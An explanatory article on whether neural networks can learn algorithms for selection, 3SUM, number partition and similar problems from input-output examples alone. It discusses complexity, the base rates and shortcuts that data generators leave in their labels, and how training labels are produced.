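# Whether neural networks can learn algorithms for sorting-style and NP-hard problems from input-output examples

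## The problems, and what learning from answers alone means

An algorithm is a fixed procedure that turns every valid input of a problem into the correct answer. Programmers usually write algorithms by hand. Researchers in neural algorithmic reasoning study whether a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called weights, can learn one through training. In the simplest form of training, the network gets only problems and their correct answers, such as many unsorted lists, each paired with its sorted version. The network may then learn a procedure that works on every list, or a rule that works only on lists resembling those in the training set. It can be hard to tell which it has learned from its answers alone.

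An instance is one concrete input, such as a particular list, and its label is the correct answer attached to it. Instances usually come from a generator, a program that draws them at random and attaches the labels. Petar Veličković, who has worked on the question since 2019, writes in The Gradient's *Neural algorithmic reasoning* that a correctly implemented algorithm works without error on inputs far larger than the examples its inventor had in mind. He contrasts this with networks, which easily fit the peculiarities of their training inputs and learn "clever hacks" instead of the procedure.

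### Five problems small enough to do by hand

The cost of an algorithm is the number of elementary steps it takes, written as a function of the input size $n$.

Selection is the problem of finding the $k$-th smallest of $n$ numbers. In the list 7, 2, 9, 4, 5, the second smallest is 4. The standard method, quickselect, picks one number as a pivot, say 5, and splits the rest into smaller numbers (2, 4) and larger ones (7, 9). Two numbers are smaller than the pivot, so the second smallest must be one of them, and the method discards the larger numbers and repeats on the smaller ones. With random pivots, the list shrinks fast enough that the total work is proportional to $n$ on average. Repeated bad pivots can raise it to the order of $n^2$, which a more careful way of choosing the pivot, called median of medians, prevents.

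3SUM is the problem of deciding whether three of $n$ given numbers add up to zero. For −8, −3, 1, 5, 7, 10 the answer is yes, because −8 + 1 + 7 = 0. Changing the 7 to a 6 makes the answer no. The textbook algorithm sorts the list, fixes one number, and searches for the other two by moving inward from both ends of the remaining list. With −8 fixed, the other two must sum to 8. The outermost pair, −3 and 10, gives 7, which is too small, so the lower end moves up to 1. Now 1 + 10 is too large, so the upper end moves down to 7, and 1 + 7 fits. The search takes at most about $n$ moves for each fixed number, so trying all $n$ numbers takes at most about $n^2$ steps.

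For decades nobody improved on $n^2$ by more than logarithmic factors. Then *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presented an algorithm for integers of moderate size that takes on the order of $n^{1.9992}$ steps. Anthropic's AI model Claude had discovered the core of it. A month later, *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) gave a different, randomized algorithm that also beats $n^2$. These results are very important in theory, but the saving is tiny. For a million numbers, $n^{1.9992}$ is about one percent below $n^2$, before counting any overhead, so the two-ended sweep is still the sensible baseline for a network.

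Number partition is the problem of splitting a list of positive integers into two groups whose sums are as close as possible. Mertens (2003), in *The Easiest Hard Problem*, uses the list 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, which splits perfectly into 8 + 7 and 6 + 5 + 4, both equal to 15. An obvious shortcut is to take the numbers from largest to smallest and always add the next one to the lighter group, but this gives {8, 5, 4} and {7, 6}, a difference of 4. A cleverer shortcut repeatedly replaces the two largest numbers with their difference, which amounts to putting them in opposite groups, and ends with a difference of 2. Both rules are fast and give respectable answers, so a network that had learned something like them would look fairly competent without having solved the problem.

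Subset sum adds a target value, and the task is to decide whether some of the given numbers add up to exactly that value. With 3, 5, 12, 14 and target 20 the answer is yes (3 + 5 + 12), and with target 21 it is no. An exact method keeps a table of every reachable sum. The table starts with just 0. The number 3 adds the sum 3, then 5 adds 5 and 8, then 12 adds 12, 15, 17 and 20, and 14 extends the table in the same way. The table never has more entries than the total of all the numbers plus one, so the number of steps is about $n$ times that total. The same table handles partition, which is subset sum with half the total as its target. Here the total is 34, so the target is 17, and the two halves are 3 + 14 and 5 + 12.

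The last problem, a geometric one, is to find the corners of the convex hull of a set of points in the plane. The hull is the shape a rubber band would take if stretched around all the points. For (0,0), (4,0), (4,3), (0,3) and (2,1), the first four are corners and (2,1) lies inside. An algorithm called Graham's scan starts from the lowest point, sorts the others by their angle from it, and visits them in that order, dropping any point where the path turns right instead of left. In the example, the path goes from (4,0) to (2,1) and then turns right to reach (4,3), so the algorithm drops (2,1). Sorting takes most of the running time, which is about $n \log n$ for $n$ points.

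Each of these problems can come in more than one version. For the list 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, the decision version of partition is to determine whether a perfect split exists (yes), the search version is to find the split ({8, 7} and {6, 5, 4}), and the value version is to find the smallest possible difference between the two sums (0). The choice matters little for an exact algorithm. Anyone with a perfect decision procedure for subset sum can find a solution by deleting numbers one at a time and checking whether the target is still reachable. This method doesn't work with a network that is right 95 percent of the time, because its errors accumulate over the repeated checks, so a good score on one version doesn't imply a good score on another.

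Published experiments use different versions for different problems. In *Tropical Attention*, Hashemi, Teska and colleagues (2025) trained networks on eleven problems, including these five. The networks had to answer yes or no for 3SUM (with a target in place of zero) and subset sum, and predict a number for partition. For selection they had to mark the position of the correct element, and for convex hull they had to label the points on the hull.

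### What "hard" means, and when it doesn't apply

Computer scientists call an algorithm efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. P is the class of decision problems that polynomial-time algorithms can solve. The decision versions of selection, 3SUM and convex hull are all in P.

NP is the class of decision problems in which every yes comes with evidence that someone can check in polynomial time. Lance Fortnow gives the example of deciding whether there are 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another, in his Computational Complexity blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). Checking a proposed group is easy, but nobody knows a way to find one that is significantly faster than trying all the groups. coNP is the class in which every no comes with such evidence. In Partition,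 anyone can confirm a yes by adding up the two sides of a perfect split, but nobody knows a kind of short proof that is always available when no perfect split exists.

A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it could be used to solve every problem in NP in polynomial time. Partition, subset sum and satisfiability are all NP-hard. Satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for the variables of a logical formula makes the formula true. For example, "(x or y) and not y" is true when x is true and y is false. The P versus NP question, still open in December 2026, is whether any NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm.

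However, such problems are not known to need exponential time. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted the long-standing assumption that they do, at least for satisfiability with three variables per clause. The exponent in the new algorithm's running time grows more slowly than the number of variables. That is still not polynomial time, and such results need not help solve real formulas. OpenAI announced a separate refutation in the same month. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which includes any input that fits in a computer.

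NP-hardness also concerns the worst case, meaning that no known efficient algorithm solves every instance. It doesn't establish how hard a typical instance is, and a network trained on randomly drawn instances is trained mostly on typical ones. Fortnow observed in Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) that existing tools can solve many practical instances of satisfiability and the travelling salesman problem, or at least come close.

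For partition, the gap has been measured in unusual detail. Mertens ran two exact search algorithms on random lists of 20-bit integers (up to about a million). The work grew exponentially with list length up to roughly 23 numbers, then fell. Past 80 numbers, the better algorithm found a perfect split on its first attempt. Perfect splits go from almost nonexistent to abundant as lists get longer, because each extra number doubles the ways to split the list while the range of possible differences hardly grows. A longer instance can therefore be easier, so success on long lists doesn't necessarily show skill.

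The size of the numbers also affects how hard partition is. The table method takes a number of steps roughly equal to $n$ times the total of the numbers. This is polynomial in the numbers' values but not in their written length, which grows only as the logarithm of the values. Such an algorithm is said to run in pseudo-polynomial time. A hundred integers of 100 bits each fill 10,000 bits, yet their total can exceed $10^{32}$, and no machine can hold a table of that size. When the numbers are small, the method is fast. Eight integers no larger than 10 add up to at most 80, so the table has fewer than 700 entries (and there are only 128 ways to split eight numbers into two groups anyway). An experiment on lists like that tests an easy problem, even though partition is NP-hard in general.

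### Training on instances and labels

A network computes a function $f_w(x)$ of the instance $x$, where $w$ stands for all its weights. Supervised training looks for weights that make the outputs agree with the labels. A loss $\ell$ measures the disagreement on one instance. For a value problem it is often the squared error, so predicting a difference of 3 when the true answer is 0 costs 9. For a yes-or-no problem the network outputs a probability, and the usual loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer: about 1.2 if that was 0.3, about 0.1 if it was 0.9. Over $m$ training instances with labels $y_i$ the average loss is

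$$L(w) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \ell\big(f_w(x_i),\, y_i\big).$$

Gradient descent starts from random weights, works out for each weight whether a small increase would raise or lower $L$, and moves all of them a little in the direction that lowers it:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\, \nabla L(w),$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. In practice each step uses a small batch of instances, and training repeats the step many thousands of times. The formula for $L$ contains the outputs and the labels and nothing about how the network got from $x$ to its output. If one setting of the weights implements a real sorting procedure and another implements a patchwork of special cases, and both give the same outputs on the training lists, their losses are identical. Whatever tips training towards the procedure has to come from somewhere else, such as the choice of instances or the design of the network.

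Four designs come up repeatedly. A feed-forward network passes the input through a series of layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of the numbers from the previous layer and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as replacing negative values with zero. The network's input has a fixed size, so a network built for eight numbers cannot accept nine.

A transformer, the design behind current language models, holds a separate vector of numbers for each element of the input. Its layers alternate between attention, which updates each element's vector with a weighted mix of the others, and a small feed-forward network, which acts on each vector separately. The weights in the mix depend on the vectors' contents, and the same layers can run on a list of any length.

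A graph network keeps a vector for each node of a graph. At each step, every node receives messages from its neighbours, combines them by taking a sum or a maximum, and updates its vector. Many classical shortest-path algorithms work in a similar way. The network can use the same weights at every step, so it can run for as many steps as an instance needs.

A recurrent network reads its input one element at a time, using the same weights at each step to update a fixed-size memory. A longer list takes more steps, but everything the network retains about the list must fit in that memory.

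Training on answers alone means that the loss compares only final outputs with labels. This excludes hints, which are intermediate states of a known algorithm that the network must reproduce as extra targets. Veličković, for instance, describes in The Gradient how he and his colleagues supervised a graph network at every step of a shortest-path algorithm. Training on answers alone also excludes execution traces, which record an algorithm's entire run; chains of thought, which are written-out reasoning that precedes the answer; and rewards, which are scores for the network's attempts, given without showing it the correct answer. Hints and traces are excluded because someone must already have the algorithm to produce them. A network that imitates them may be useful, but it hasn't found the procedure from input-output examples.

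Even when training uses only answers, some labels carry more information than others. A yes-or-no label for 3SUM carries at most one bit and doesn't identify the three numbers responsible. The label for selection among eight numbers identifies one position, which takes three bits. A convex hull label has a separate bit for every point. Finding a procedure from one bit per instance seems harder than finding one from more informative labels.

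### Three meanings of "solve"

When a paper reports that a network solves a problem, the claim can mean one of three things. The network may score well on new instances from the generator that supplied its training data. It may also score well on instances of a different kind, such as longer ones (a length shift), ones with numbers outside the training range (a value shift, such as training on −5 to 5 and testing on −10 to 10), or ones from another source. Or it may have a general algorithm, which gives the right answer on every valid instance of every size. *Neural Execution Engines* (Yan, Swersky and colleagues, 2020) calls success on unseen instances from the training distribution ordinary generalization, and success on any input distribution strong generalization.

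Their sorting experiment shows how much these can differ. They trained a transformer on lists of at most eight integers, each between 0 and 255, and counted exact matches with the correctly sorted output. At length eight the network did well, and after some adjustments to its design it was almost perfect. There are about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ possible lists of that length, so the network can't have memorized the answers and must have learned some rule. Yet on lists of 100 numbers, the unadjusted network's accuracy fell below 10 percent, and the adjusted versions also became much less accurate as the lists grew.

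A network could behave this way if it had one comparison wired up for each of the 28 pairs of slots in a list of eight. For each number, it could count how many of the others are smaller and put the number in the corresponding place. It would sort every list of eight correctly, including lists with numbers far beyond 255 if the comparisons were exact, but it would have no way to handle a ninth number. Yan and colleagues found a less tidy pattern inside their transformer. On short lists, the attention weights were concentrated on the next number, but as the output went past eight numbers, they spread over many elements, and the network often produced the same number repeatedly.

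The transformer wasn't learning from answers alone, because at each stage it also received the part of the list that was already sorted. Even with this help, it failed on long lists. When the researchers added a mechanism that hides the numbers already dealt with, the network sorted lists of 100 without error, although they were more than ten times as long as the lists it was trained on. This doesn't prove that it learned a general algorithm, because no finite set of test lists can prove that.

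NP-hard problems pose a further obstacle. If a single trained network could answer every instance of satisfiability correctly with a polynomial amount of arithmetic, then P would equal NP, which Fortnow, like most of his colleagues, does not believe. Complexity theory presents no such obstacle to a network that performs selection or finds convex hulls correctly at every size. Fortnow also points out in the Computational Complexity post that even if P ≠ NP, neural networks could work perfectly well on the instances people care about. For satisfiability, or for partition with very large numbers, the realistic question is therefore how wide a range of instances a network can handle and how quickly its accuracy drops outside that range.

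## Drawing the training instances

How well a trained network performs on new instances depends heavily on how its training instances were generated. Training lowers the loss only on those instances, so it favours any rule that fits their labels, even a crude one. If 99 percent of the labels are yes, a network that always answers yes is already 99 percent accurate, and the few remaining errors provide little training signal. For partition and 3SUM, the share of yes labels depends mostly on the length of the lists and the range of the numbers, and it is easy to calculate before training.

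### Perfect partitions in a random list

Suppose a generator draws $n$ integers independently and uniformly from 1 to $M$ and keeps only lists with an even total, because integers with an odd total cannot be split into two groups with equal sums. How many perfect partitions should we expect such a list to have?

*A physicist's approach to number partitioning* gives an informal version of the argument. When the difference between the two groups is written in binary, the leading bit is zero in about half of all partitions, the next bit is also zero in about half of those, and so on. For $b$-bit numbers, halving the $2^{n-1}$ possible partitions roughly $b$ times leaves the perfect ones, so they should be plentiful when $b$ is well below $n$ and almost nonexistent when $b$ is well above it.

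Mertens makes this more exact by treating the difference as the end point of a random walk. Give each number $a_i$ a sign $s_i$, plus for one group and minus for the other, so that the difference is $D = s_1a_1 + \dots + s_na_n$. With random signs, each term has mean zero and variance of about $M^2/3$. For large $n$ the sum is therefore close to a normal distribution with variance $nM^2/3$, whose density at zero is $1/(M\sqrt{2\pi n/3})$. Since the total is even, $D$ can only take even values, and this doubles the probability that it is exactly zero. Multiplying by the $2^n$ sign patterns gives the expected number of patterns with $D = 0$. Each partition appears twice among them, because flipping every sign leaves the two groups unchanged, so the expected number of perfect partitions is

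$$\mu \approx \frac{2^n}{M\sqrt{2\pi n/3}}.$$

For 20 numbers, the square root is about 6.5. With 10-bit numbers ($M = 2^{10}$), $\mu$ is about 160, and the label is almost always yes. With 30-bit numbers, $\mu$ is about 0.00015, and the label is almost always no. In either case, a network could reach near-perfect accuracy by giving the same answer for every input.

Keeping lists with odd totals can hide this imbalance. With 20 ten-bit numbers, about half of the labels are then no, so the data set looks balanced. But the label is yes almost exactly when the total is even, so the network can get nearly every label right by checking parity, without searching for a split.

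In the value version, the smallest difference with ten-bit numbers is nearly always 0, or 1 if the total is odd. With 30-bit numbers it varies from list to list, and averages about 6,600 according to an approximation by Mertens that treats the differences of all the partitions as independent random numbers. *Phase Transition in the Number Partitioning Problem* also reports that in this regime the best partition is unique and takes exponential time to find. The 30-bit generator therefore makes the value version very hard, even though it makes the decision version trivial.

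### The transition between yes and no

If the differences are roughly independent, the probability of at least one perfect partition is $1 - e^{-\mu}$. It equals one half when $\mu = \ln 2 \approx 0.69$, which for 20 numbers means $M \approx 230{,}000$, or just under 18 bits. The answer changes from almost always yes to almost always no as the ratio of bits to list length passes a value close to 1, and the change becomes more abrupt as $n$ grows. Physicists call this a phase transition. The transition lies close to the peak in search effort that Mertens found at about 23 numbers of 20 bits.

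Random satisfiability has a transition too, governed by the number of clauses per variable. *The Scaling Window of the 2-SAT Transition* notes that the hardest instances of such problems seem to be concentrated there. Researchers now routinely use instances from the transition region to benchmark algorithms, according to *Phase transition and landscape statistics of the number partitioning problem*. The region is also useful for training a network because satisfiable and unsatisfiable instances are both common there.

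The expected number of solutions can also be misleading in satisfiability problems. A random clause on three variables rules out one eighth of all assignments, so a formula with $n$ variables and $m$ clauses has $2^n(7/8)^m$ satisfying assignments on average. That average falls below one at about 5.2 clauses per variable, but numerical estimates of the point where formulas change from mostly satisfiable to mostly unsatisfiable are near 4.27. Between these two ratios, most formulas have no solutions, but a few have enormous numbers of them and pull up the average. Labelling a sample and counting the satisfiable formulas is therefore worthwhile even when a formula for the average is available.

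### 3SUM, where "no" becomes rare

In a common variant of 3SUM, each number lies between 0 and $M-1$, and the task is to decide whether any three numbers at different positions add up to a multiple of $M$. For any first two numbers, exactly one value of the third completes a match, so each triple matches with probability $1/M$. The expected number of matches is therefore the number of triples divided by $M$.

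*Triangle Multiplication Is All You Need for Biomolecular Structure Representations* (Ouyang-Zhang, Murugan and colleagues, 2025) includes this problem as a side test of network designs meant for proteins, with 16 numbers and $M = 64$. Sixteen numbers contain 560 triples, so a random list has 8.75 matches on average. If the matches were independent, about one list in 6,300 would have none.

The true share of "no" lists is higher because random lists contain repeated values. Two copies of a number produce the same sums, so a list with repeats has fewer distinct combinations that could sum to zero. A list of 16 different numbers has 560 such combinations, while a list of 12 different numbers, four of them appearing twice, has 264. This lowers the expected number of zero sums to about 4.1 and makes a "no" roughly a hundred times as likely. Averaged over the repeats that occur in random lists,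 roughly one list in 300 is a "no".

The proportion of lists whose answer is yes also rises with length. At $M = 64$, a list of eight numbers has 56 triples and 0.875 expected matches, so the answer is yes for about 58 percent of lists. At 16 numbers, it is yes for over 99 percent. A network that was trained on short lists and merely favoured yes would therefore appear to improve on longer ones.

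Generators can also err in the opposite direction, by producing too few matches. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, used lists of digit tuples, such as (0, 5), in which a match is three tuples that sum to zero modulo 10 in every digit. If tuples are drawn uniformly, each extra digit cuts the expected number of matches tenfold. *Understanding Hidden Computations in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) describes a similar data set, with seven uniformly drawn tuples of three digits each, as balanced. Seven tuples contain 35 triples, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching, so about 3.5 percent of such lists would have a match, and always answering no would be right more than 96 percent of the time. If the labels were balanced, the generator must have done more than draw tuples uniformly.

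### Balancing, and the traces it leaves

The simplest way to balance the labels is rejection sampling, which means drawing instances, labeling them, and discarding surplus ones until both labels are equally common. In the 3SUM setting above, collecting 50,000 "no" lists takes around 15 million draws, which requires little compute. But among lists of twenty 30-bit numbers with an even total, only about one in 6,600 has a perfect partition, and the generator must search each list to check whether it has one.

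Rejection doesn't distort the lists with a given label, but it makes any difference between the two groups a far more useful clue. In the 3SUM example, a random list has 14.2 different values on average, and by the same rough count as before, a "no" list has about 12.8. On a balanced data set, a rule that answers no whenever a list has 13 or fewer different values would be right nearly three quarters of the time without adding any numbers. Ouyang-Zhang and colleagues report training on balanced data sets but don't describe how they balanced them, so it is hard to tell how much of their networks' accuracy such a rule could match.

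Other patterns in the data can reveal the answer. When $M$ is even, three odd numbers can never add up to a multiple of $M$, so the answer for a list of odd numbers is always "no". This matters little in random data, where only one in 65,536 lists of 16 numbers is all odd. But if a generator deliberately built "no" lists this way, a network could recognize them just by checking that every number is odd.

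When yes is the rare label, the generator can plant a solution in each instance, which guarantees the label without a search. For 3SUM, it draws two numbers, sets a third to the value that completes the sum, adds random numbers and shuffles. For partition, it draws all numbers but one, assigns them to two groups, and sets the last number to the difference between the groups' sums, starting again if that difference is zero or larger than $M$.

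Every planted partition list has an even total. If the generator draws the "no" lists without regard to parity, half of them have odd totals, and a rule that only checks parity scores 75 percent on a balanced set. Planting is also more likely to produce lists with many solutions, since it can generate them in more ways. It doesn't help when "no" is the rare label, as in 3SUM with 16 numbers and $M = 64$.

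Some data sets need more than two groups. *Strassen Attention, Split VC Dimension and Compositionality in Transformers* (2025) uses lists of 30 to 35 numbers with $M = 37$ and labels each position by whether its number belongs to a match. The generator balances the lists across four bins, from under 25 percent positive positions to over 75 percent. In a random list of this kind, each number has at least 406 pairs of possible partners and so about 11 expected matches, which would put practically every list in the top bin. The lists in the lower bins must therefore be quite unusual, and a network may be able to recognise them by whatever makes them unusual.

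Amiraslani and Gao (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Attention*, avoided both rejection and planting by choosing $M$ to suit the length. They too label each position. A number with $L$ candidate pairs of partners has no match with probability about $e^{-L/M}$, which is one half when $M = L/\ln 2$. They picked the $M$ whose measured rate was closest to one half, which was 30 for six numbers and 56 for eight. All their rates were within four percentage points of one half.

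The same method works with one label per list. The table gives the ranges, calculated from the formulas above, at which about half of random lists have the label yes. It covers partition with even totals and 3SUM modulo $M$.

| Numbers in the list | $M$ for partition | $M$ for 3SUM |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 90 | 81 |
| 12 | 1,200 | 320 |
| 16 | 16,000 | 810 |
| 20 | 230,000 | 1,600 |

At these settings, repeats are less common, and neither label is so rare that only instances with unusual structure have it. However, the range has to grow with the length of the list, cubically for 3SUM and exponentially for partition. Amiraslani and Gao stopped at eight numbers because their encoding of numbers required a wider network for each increase in $M$, so a failure on longer lists could have come from the encoding instead of the attention mechanism they wanted to test.

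### Experiments that changed only the distribution

*On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) was an early demonstration that networks use clues like these instead of learning the real procedure. Zhang, Li and colleagues trained BERT, a transformer language model from 2018, on small logic puzzles. Each puzzle gave some facts and if-then rules, and BERT had to tell whether a statement followed from them. They also constructed by hand a set of weights that solves every puzzle in the set, so the network was large enough for the task.

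The researchers used two generators to make the puzzles. One drew facts and rules at random and then worked out the label. The other first decided which statements would be true and then drew facts and rules consistent with them. Either could produce any puzzle in the set. On puzzles that take six steps of reasoning, a network trained with the first generator scored 95.5 percent on new puzzles from that generator and 57.3 percent on puzzles from the second. On two-step puzzles, a network trained with the second generator scored 99.9 percent on puzzles from that generator and 53.0 percent on puzzles from the first. A network trained on a mixture scored high on both, but its accuracy fell to 55.2 percent on six-step puzzles from a slightly altered version of the second generator.

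One clue to the label was the number of rules. The more rules a puzzle has, the more statements follow from them, and with 80 rules the first generator's label was true 92.7 percent of the time. Zhang and colleagues removed this clue for puzzles with up to 80 rules, about 90 percent of the data set, by drawing ten times as many puzzles and discarding most of them so that both labels were about equally common at each number of rules. Accuracy on the other generator's six-step puzzles rose from 57.3 to 68.1 percent, which still left most of the gap. Removing several clues at once soon became impractical, because balancing just one combination of three features would have required at least 55 times as many puzzles. The experiment shows that a near-perfect score on the training generator, even if that generator can produce every possible instance, is weak evidence that a network has learned the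 procedure. BERT is a small and old model, though, so another network might still be able to learn the procedure from such data.

A natural response is to flatten the distribution so that rare, difficult cases appear as often as easy ones. In *Transformers know more than they can tell*, Charton and Narayanan (2025) tested this on a function from the Collatz problem in number theory. For an odd number $n$, the function repeatedly replaces $n$ with $(3n+1)/2$ until the result is even, then halves it until it is odd. Starting from 7, the first loop runs three times, giving 11, 17 and 26, and the second gives the answer, 13. For random odd numbers, the first loop runs once in half of the cases, twice in a quarter, and so on, so long loops are rare.

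One study trained transformers on hundreds of millions of input-output pairs, using a separate network for each number base from 2 to 57. The networks learned short loops before longer ones. Networks using the best bases reached 99.7 percent accuracy, although the base-24 network was wrong on every input whose first loop ran 11 times or more. Those inputs make up only a tenth of a percent of the total, so they barely affect the score.

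Then the researchers changed how often each length of the first loop appeared in training and kept the test set as it was. In the uniform version, all lengths from 1 to 16 were equally common. In the log-uniform version, a length $k$ appeared in proportion to $1/k$, which is in between. Some of the results, in percent correct on the unchanged test set, were:

| Base | Natural | Log-uniform | Uniform |
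|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 99.7 | 100 | 100 |
| 32 | 99.8 | 97.6 | 93.9 |
| 22 | 89.7 | 89.0 | 77.8 |
| 50 | 89.5 | 87.2 | 49.3 |
| 33 | 89.1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 27 | 71.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 |

With uniform training, learning collapsed almost completely in odd bases. In even bases, where the last digits directly show, at least in part, how long the loops are, most networks still learned, though many did worse than with the natural distribution. The base 24 network improved slightly, and since its score rounds to 100, it must have got at least about half of the very long loops right. Charton and Narayanan conclude that, at least in odd bases, the networks need the natural distribution, with its many easy cases, to start learning. This doesn't hold for every problem. They point out that a more even distribution brought large improvements in Charton's earlier work on greatest common divisors.

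Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, found something similar with a deliberate shortcut. The task was to tell whether the sum of five integers between 0 and 19 is odd or even, and the shortcut was to check only whether the largest integer is odd or even. The researchers varied how often the shortcut gave the right answer in training, then tested the networks on 2,048 lists where it was always wrong. A network passed if it got every list right at any checkpoint.

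A two-layer transformer with two attention heads per layer passed more often when the shortcut was right for more of the training instances. None of 30 training runs passed when the shortcut was right half the time, 43 percent passed when it was right 70 percent of the time, and 77 percent passed when it was right 90 percent of the time. With a shortcut based on the first number instead of the largest, the rates were 0, 67 and 77 percent. These results go against the usual advice, which is to discard instances until the shortcut is right only half the time and so carries no information.

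Chou and Hoang's explanation is that a network quickly learns a strong shortcut when one is available. The lists where the shortcut works then contribute almost nothing to the loss, so the exceptions dominate the weight updates. If the network has enough capacity for a second mechanism, training on the exceptions builds it. On balanced data, the network never learns the shortcut, so this process never starts. Measurements of the updates during training fit this account, but Chou and Hoang did not test it by intervening on the mechanism.

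The imbalance here is in how often the shortcut agrees with the label, not in the number of odd and even labels, so the result does not support using a data set that is 99 percent yes. Imbalance also did not help in every setting. One-layer networks with a single head passed in 33 percent of runs on balanced data and in none at 90 percent, because they kept using the shortcut. When the numbers only went up to 10, the two-layer, two-head network passed in all ten runs on balanced data. Every test list had five numbers from the training range, so passing is not evidence that a network learned a general algorithm.

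These findings are compatible with the benefit that Zhang and colleagues got from balancing. BERT fit its training data easily and relied on a shortcut that balancing removed, whereas the small transformers, trained on balanced data, learned no rule that worked on new lists. Balancing seems a sensible default, but if a network makes no progress on balanced data, adding easier or more predictable instances may help it start learning. Only the training set should be skewed this way, because the test set still needs plenty of instances on which the shortcut fails.

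### Setting the generator

It is best to choose the size range first and have the generator draw a size before it draws each instance. Sampling uniformly over all instances yields almost only the largest ones. More than 99 percent of all lists of up to eight integers between 0 and 255 contain exactly eight integers. In the logic puzzles of Zhang and colleagues, over 99.99 percent of uniformly drawn instances would have had the maximum number of both statements and rules. Training at several sizes also makes it harder for a network to rely on one fixed comparison for each pair of input positions.

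For partition, the range of values in the training instances determines whether the problem is hard, since small numbers make it easy to solve with a table of reachable sums. The range should leave out some values so that the network can later be tested on numbers outside it.

Length and range together determine the density, meaning the expected number of solutions per instance. Lengthening the lists therefore also changes either the range or the density. Reporting the base rate at every length at least shows which of the two changed. Training at several densities, not only at the transition, keeps some easy instances in the training set, which the Collatz results suggest can matter.

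Where possible, the labels should be balanced by choosing the range of the numbers, and so the density, as in the table. Where that isn't possible, rejection is safer than planting because it doesn't change the distribution of instances within each label. In both cases, it is worth testing how well a few simple features, such as the parity of the total, the number of different values or the size of the largest number, predict the labels in the finished data set. If one of them gives 75 percent accuracy, a network's 80 percent is weak evidence that it has learned an algorithm.

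Diversity is the least understood of these choices. BERT trained on a mix of two generators still failed on a third. Varying the questions asked about the inputs may help more than varying the inputs themselves. In *Small Models, Smarter Learning* (2025), small transformers trained to add three numbers from 900 labelled triplets reached about 50 percent accuracy on new triplets when training stopped early. They reached 100 percent when the training examples also included the maximum and median of the same 900 triplets. Networks trained only on sums also learned to add after much longer training, but they needed considerably more parameters.

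## Producing the labels

A generator has to attach the correct answer to each instance it draws. This is easy for selection, 3SUM and convex hull, because a program can run the textbook algorithm. No known algorithm is fast on every instance of an NP-hard problem, so researchers keep the instances small enough to solve, accept approximate answers, or build each instance around an answer chosen beforehand. These choices affect what a network can learn. A theorem from 2020 also limits how much of an NP-hard problem any fast generator can cover.

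### Exact solvers and heuristics

An exact solver adds no bias of its own, provided it labels every instance the generator draws. If the solver has a time limit and the generator drops the instances that exceed it, the hardest ones will be missing from the data. Computing time depends on the size of the instances. Trying all 524,288 ways to split 20 numbers into two groups is practical even for a million lists. For 60 numbers, trying every split would take far too long, but the table of reachable sums still works if the numbers are small enough.

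The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities, has a similar limit. The Held–Karp algorithm solves it exactly in about $2^n n^2$ steps for $n$ cities, which is about 400 million steps for 20 cities and $3 \times 10^{18}$ for 50. Vinyals, Fortunato and Jaitly (2015), in *Pointer Networks*, used this algorithm to label problems with up to 20 cities. For larger problems, they took labels from heuristics, fast methods that usually find a good route but not always the shortest.

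A heuristic's mistakes are systematic. For the list 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, the rule that always adds the next number to the lighter group gives a difference of 4, although a perfect split exists. A network that matched such labels exactly would have learned the rule rather than how to solve the problem. More data doesn't help, because the heuristic's errors are all in the same direction, with differences that are never smaller than the smallest possible.

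The 50-city results in *Pointer Networks* show how much the choice of heuristic matters. A network trained on tours from the weakest of three heuristics produced tours averaging 6.42 in length, slightly shorter than the heuristic's own 6.46. With labels from the best heuristic, the network's average fell to 6.09, but the heuristic's own average was 5.79. Approximate labels for 50-city problems were more useful here than exact labels for smaller ones. A network trained on optimal tours of 5 to 20 cities averaged 7.66 on 50 cities, worse than all the others.

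### Working backwards from a solution

Planting the answer, as in the partition lists whose even totals revealed their labels, avoids the need for a solver. A generator can also plant a "no" answer. For example, a satisfiability formula that contains the four clauses "x or y", "x or not y", "not x or y" and "not x or not y" is unsatisfiable whatever else is in it. Producing the label this way takes almost no computation, but a network may learn to detect the planted clauses.

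Alfarano, Charton and Hayat (2024), in *Global Lyapunov functions*, used this approach on a problem that has no general solution method. A dynamical system is a set of equations $\dot{x} = f(x)$ describing how some quantities change over time. A Lyapunov function $V$ for the system resembles the energy of a marble rolling in a bowl with friction. It is zero at the resting point, positive everywhere else, grows without limit far away, and never increases as the system moves, which means that

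$$\nabla V(x) \cdot f(x) \le 0.$$

If such a function exists, the system is stable, meaning that it stays near the resting point when it starts close enough to it. Finding $V$ from $f$ can be very hard, but going from $V$ to $f$ is much easier, so the researchers drew a random $V$ and built a system in which $V$ never increases over time.

The simplest such system is $f = -\nabla V$, which always moves straight downhill, but a network could recover $V$ from it just by integrating, which is a much easier task. Alfarano and colleagues instead multiplied each component of $-\nabla V$ by a random non-negative function and added random motion at right angles to the gradient, which leaves $V$ unchanged. If the program scaled these sideways directions to length one, the factor $1/\lVert\nabla V\rVert$ would appear in the equations, and a network could use it to work out the gradient. The researchers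 therefore chose directions that avoid this factor, and they simplified the finished equations to hide other traces of the construction. As a simpler example, they note that the roots of $(X-3)(X-5)(X-7)$ can be read directly from its factors, so a network should see the polynomial only after the brackets have been multiplied out.

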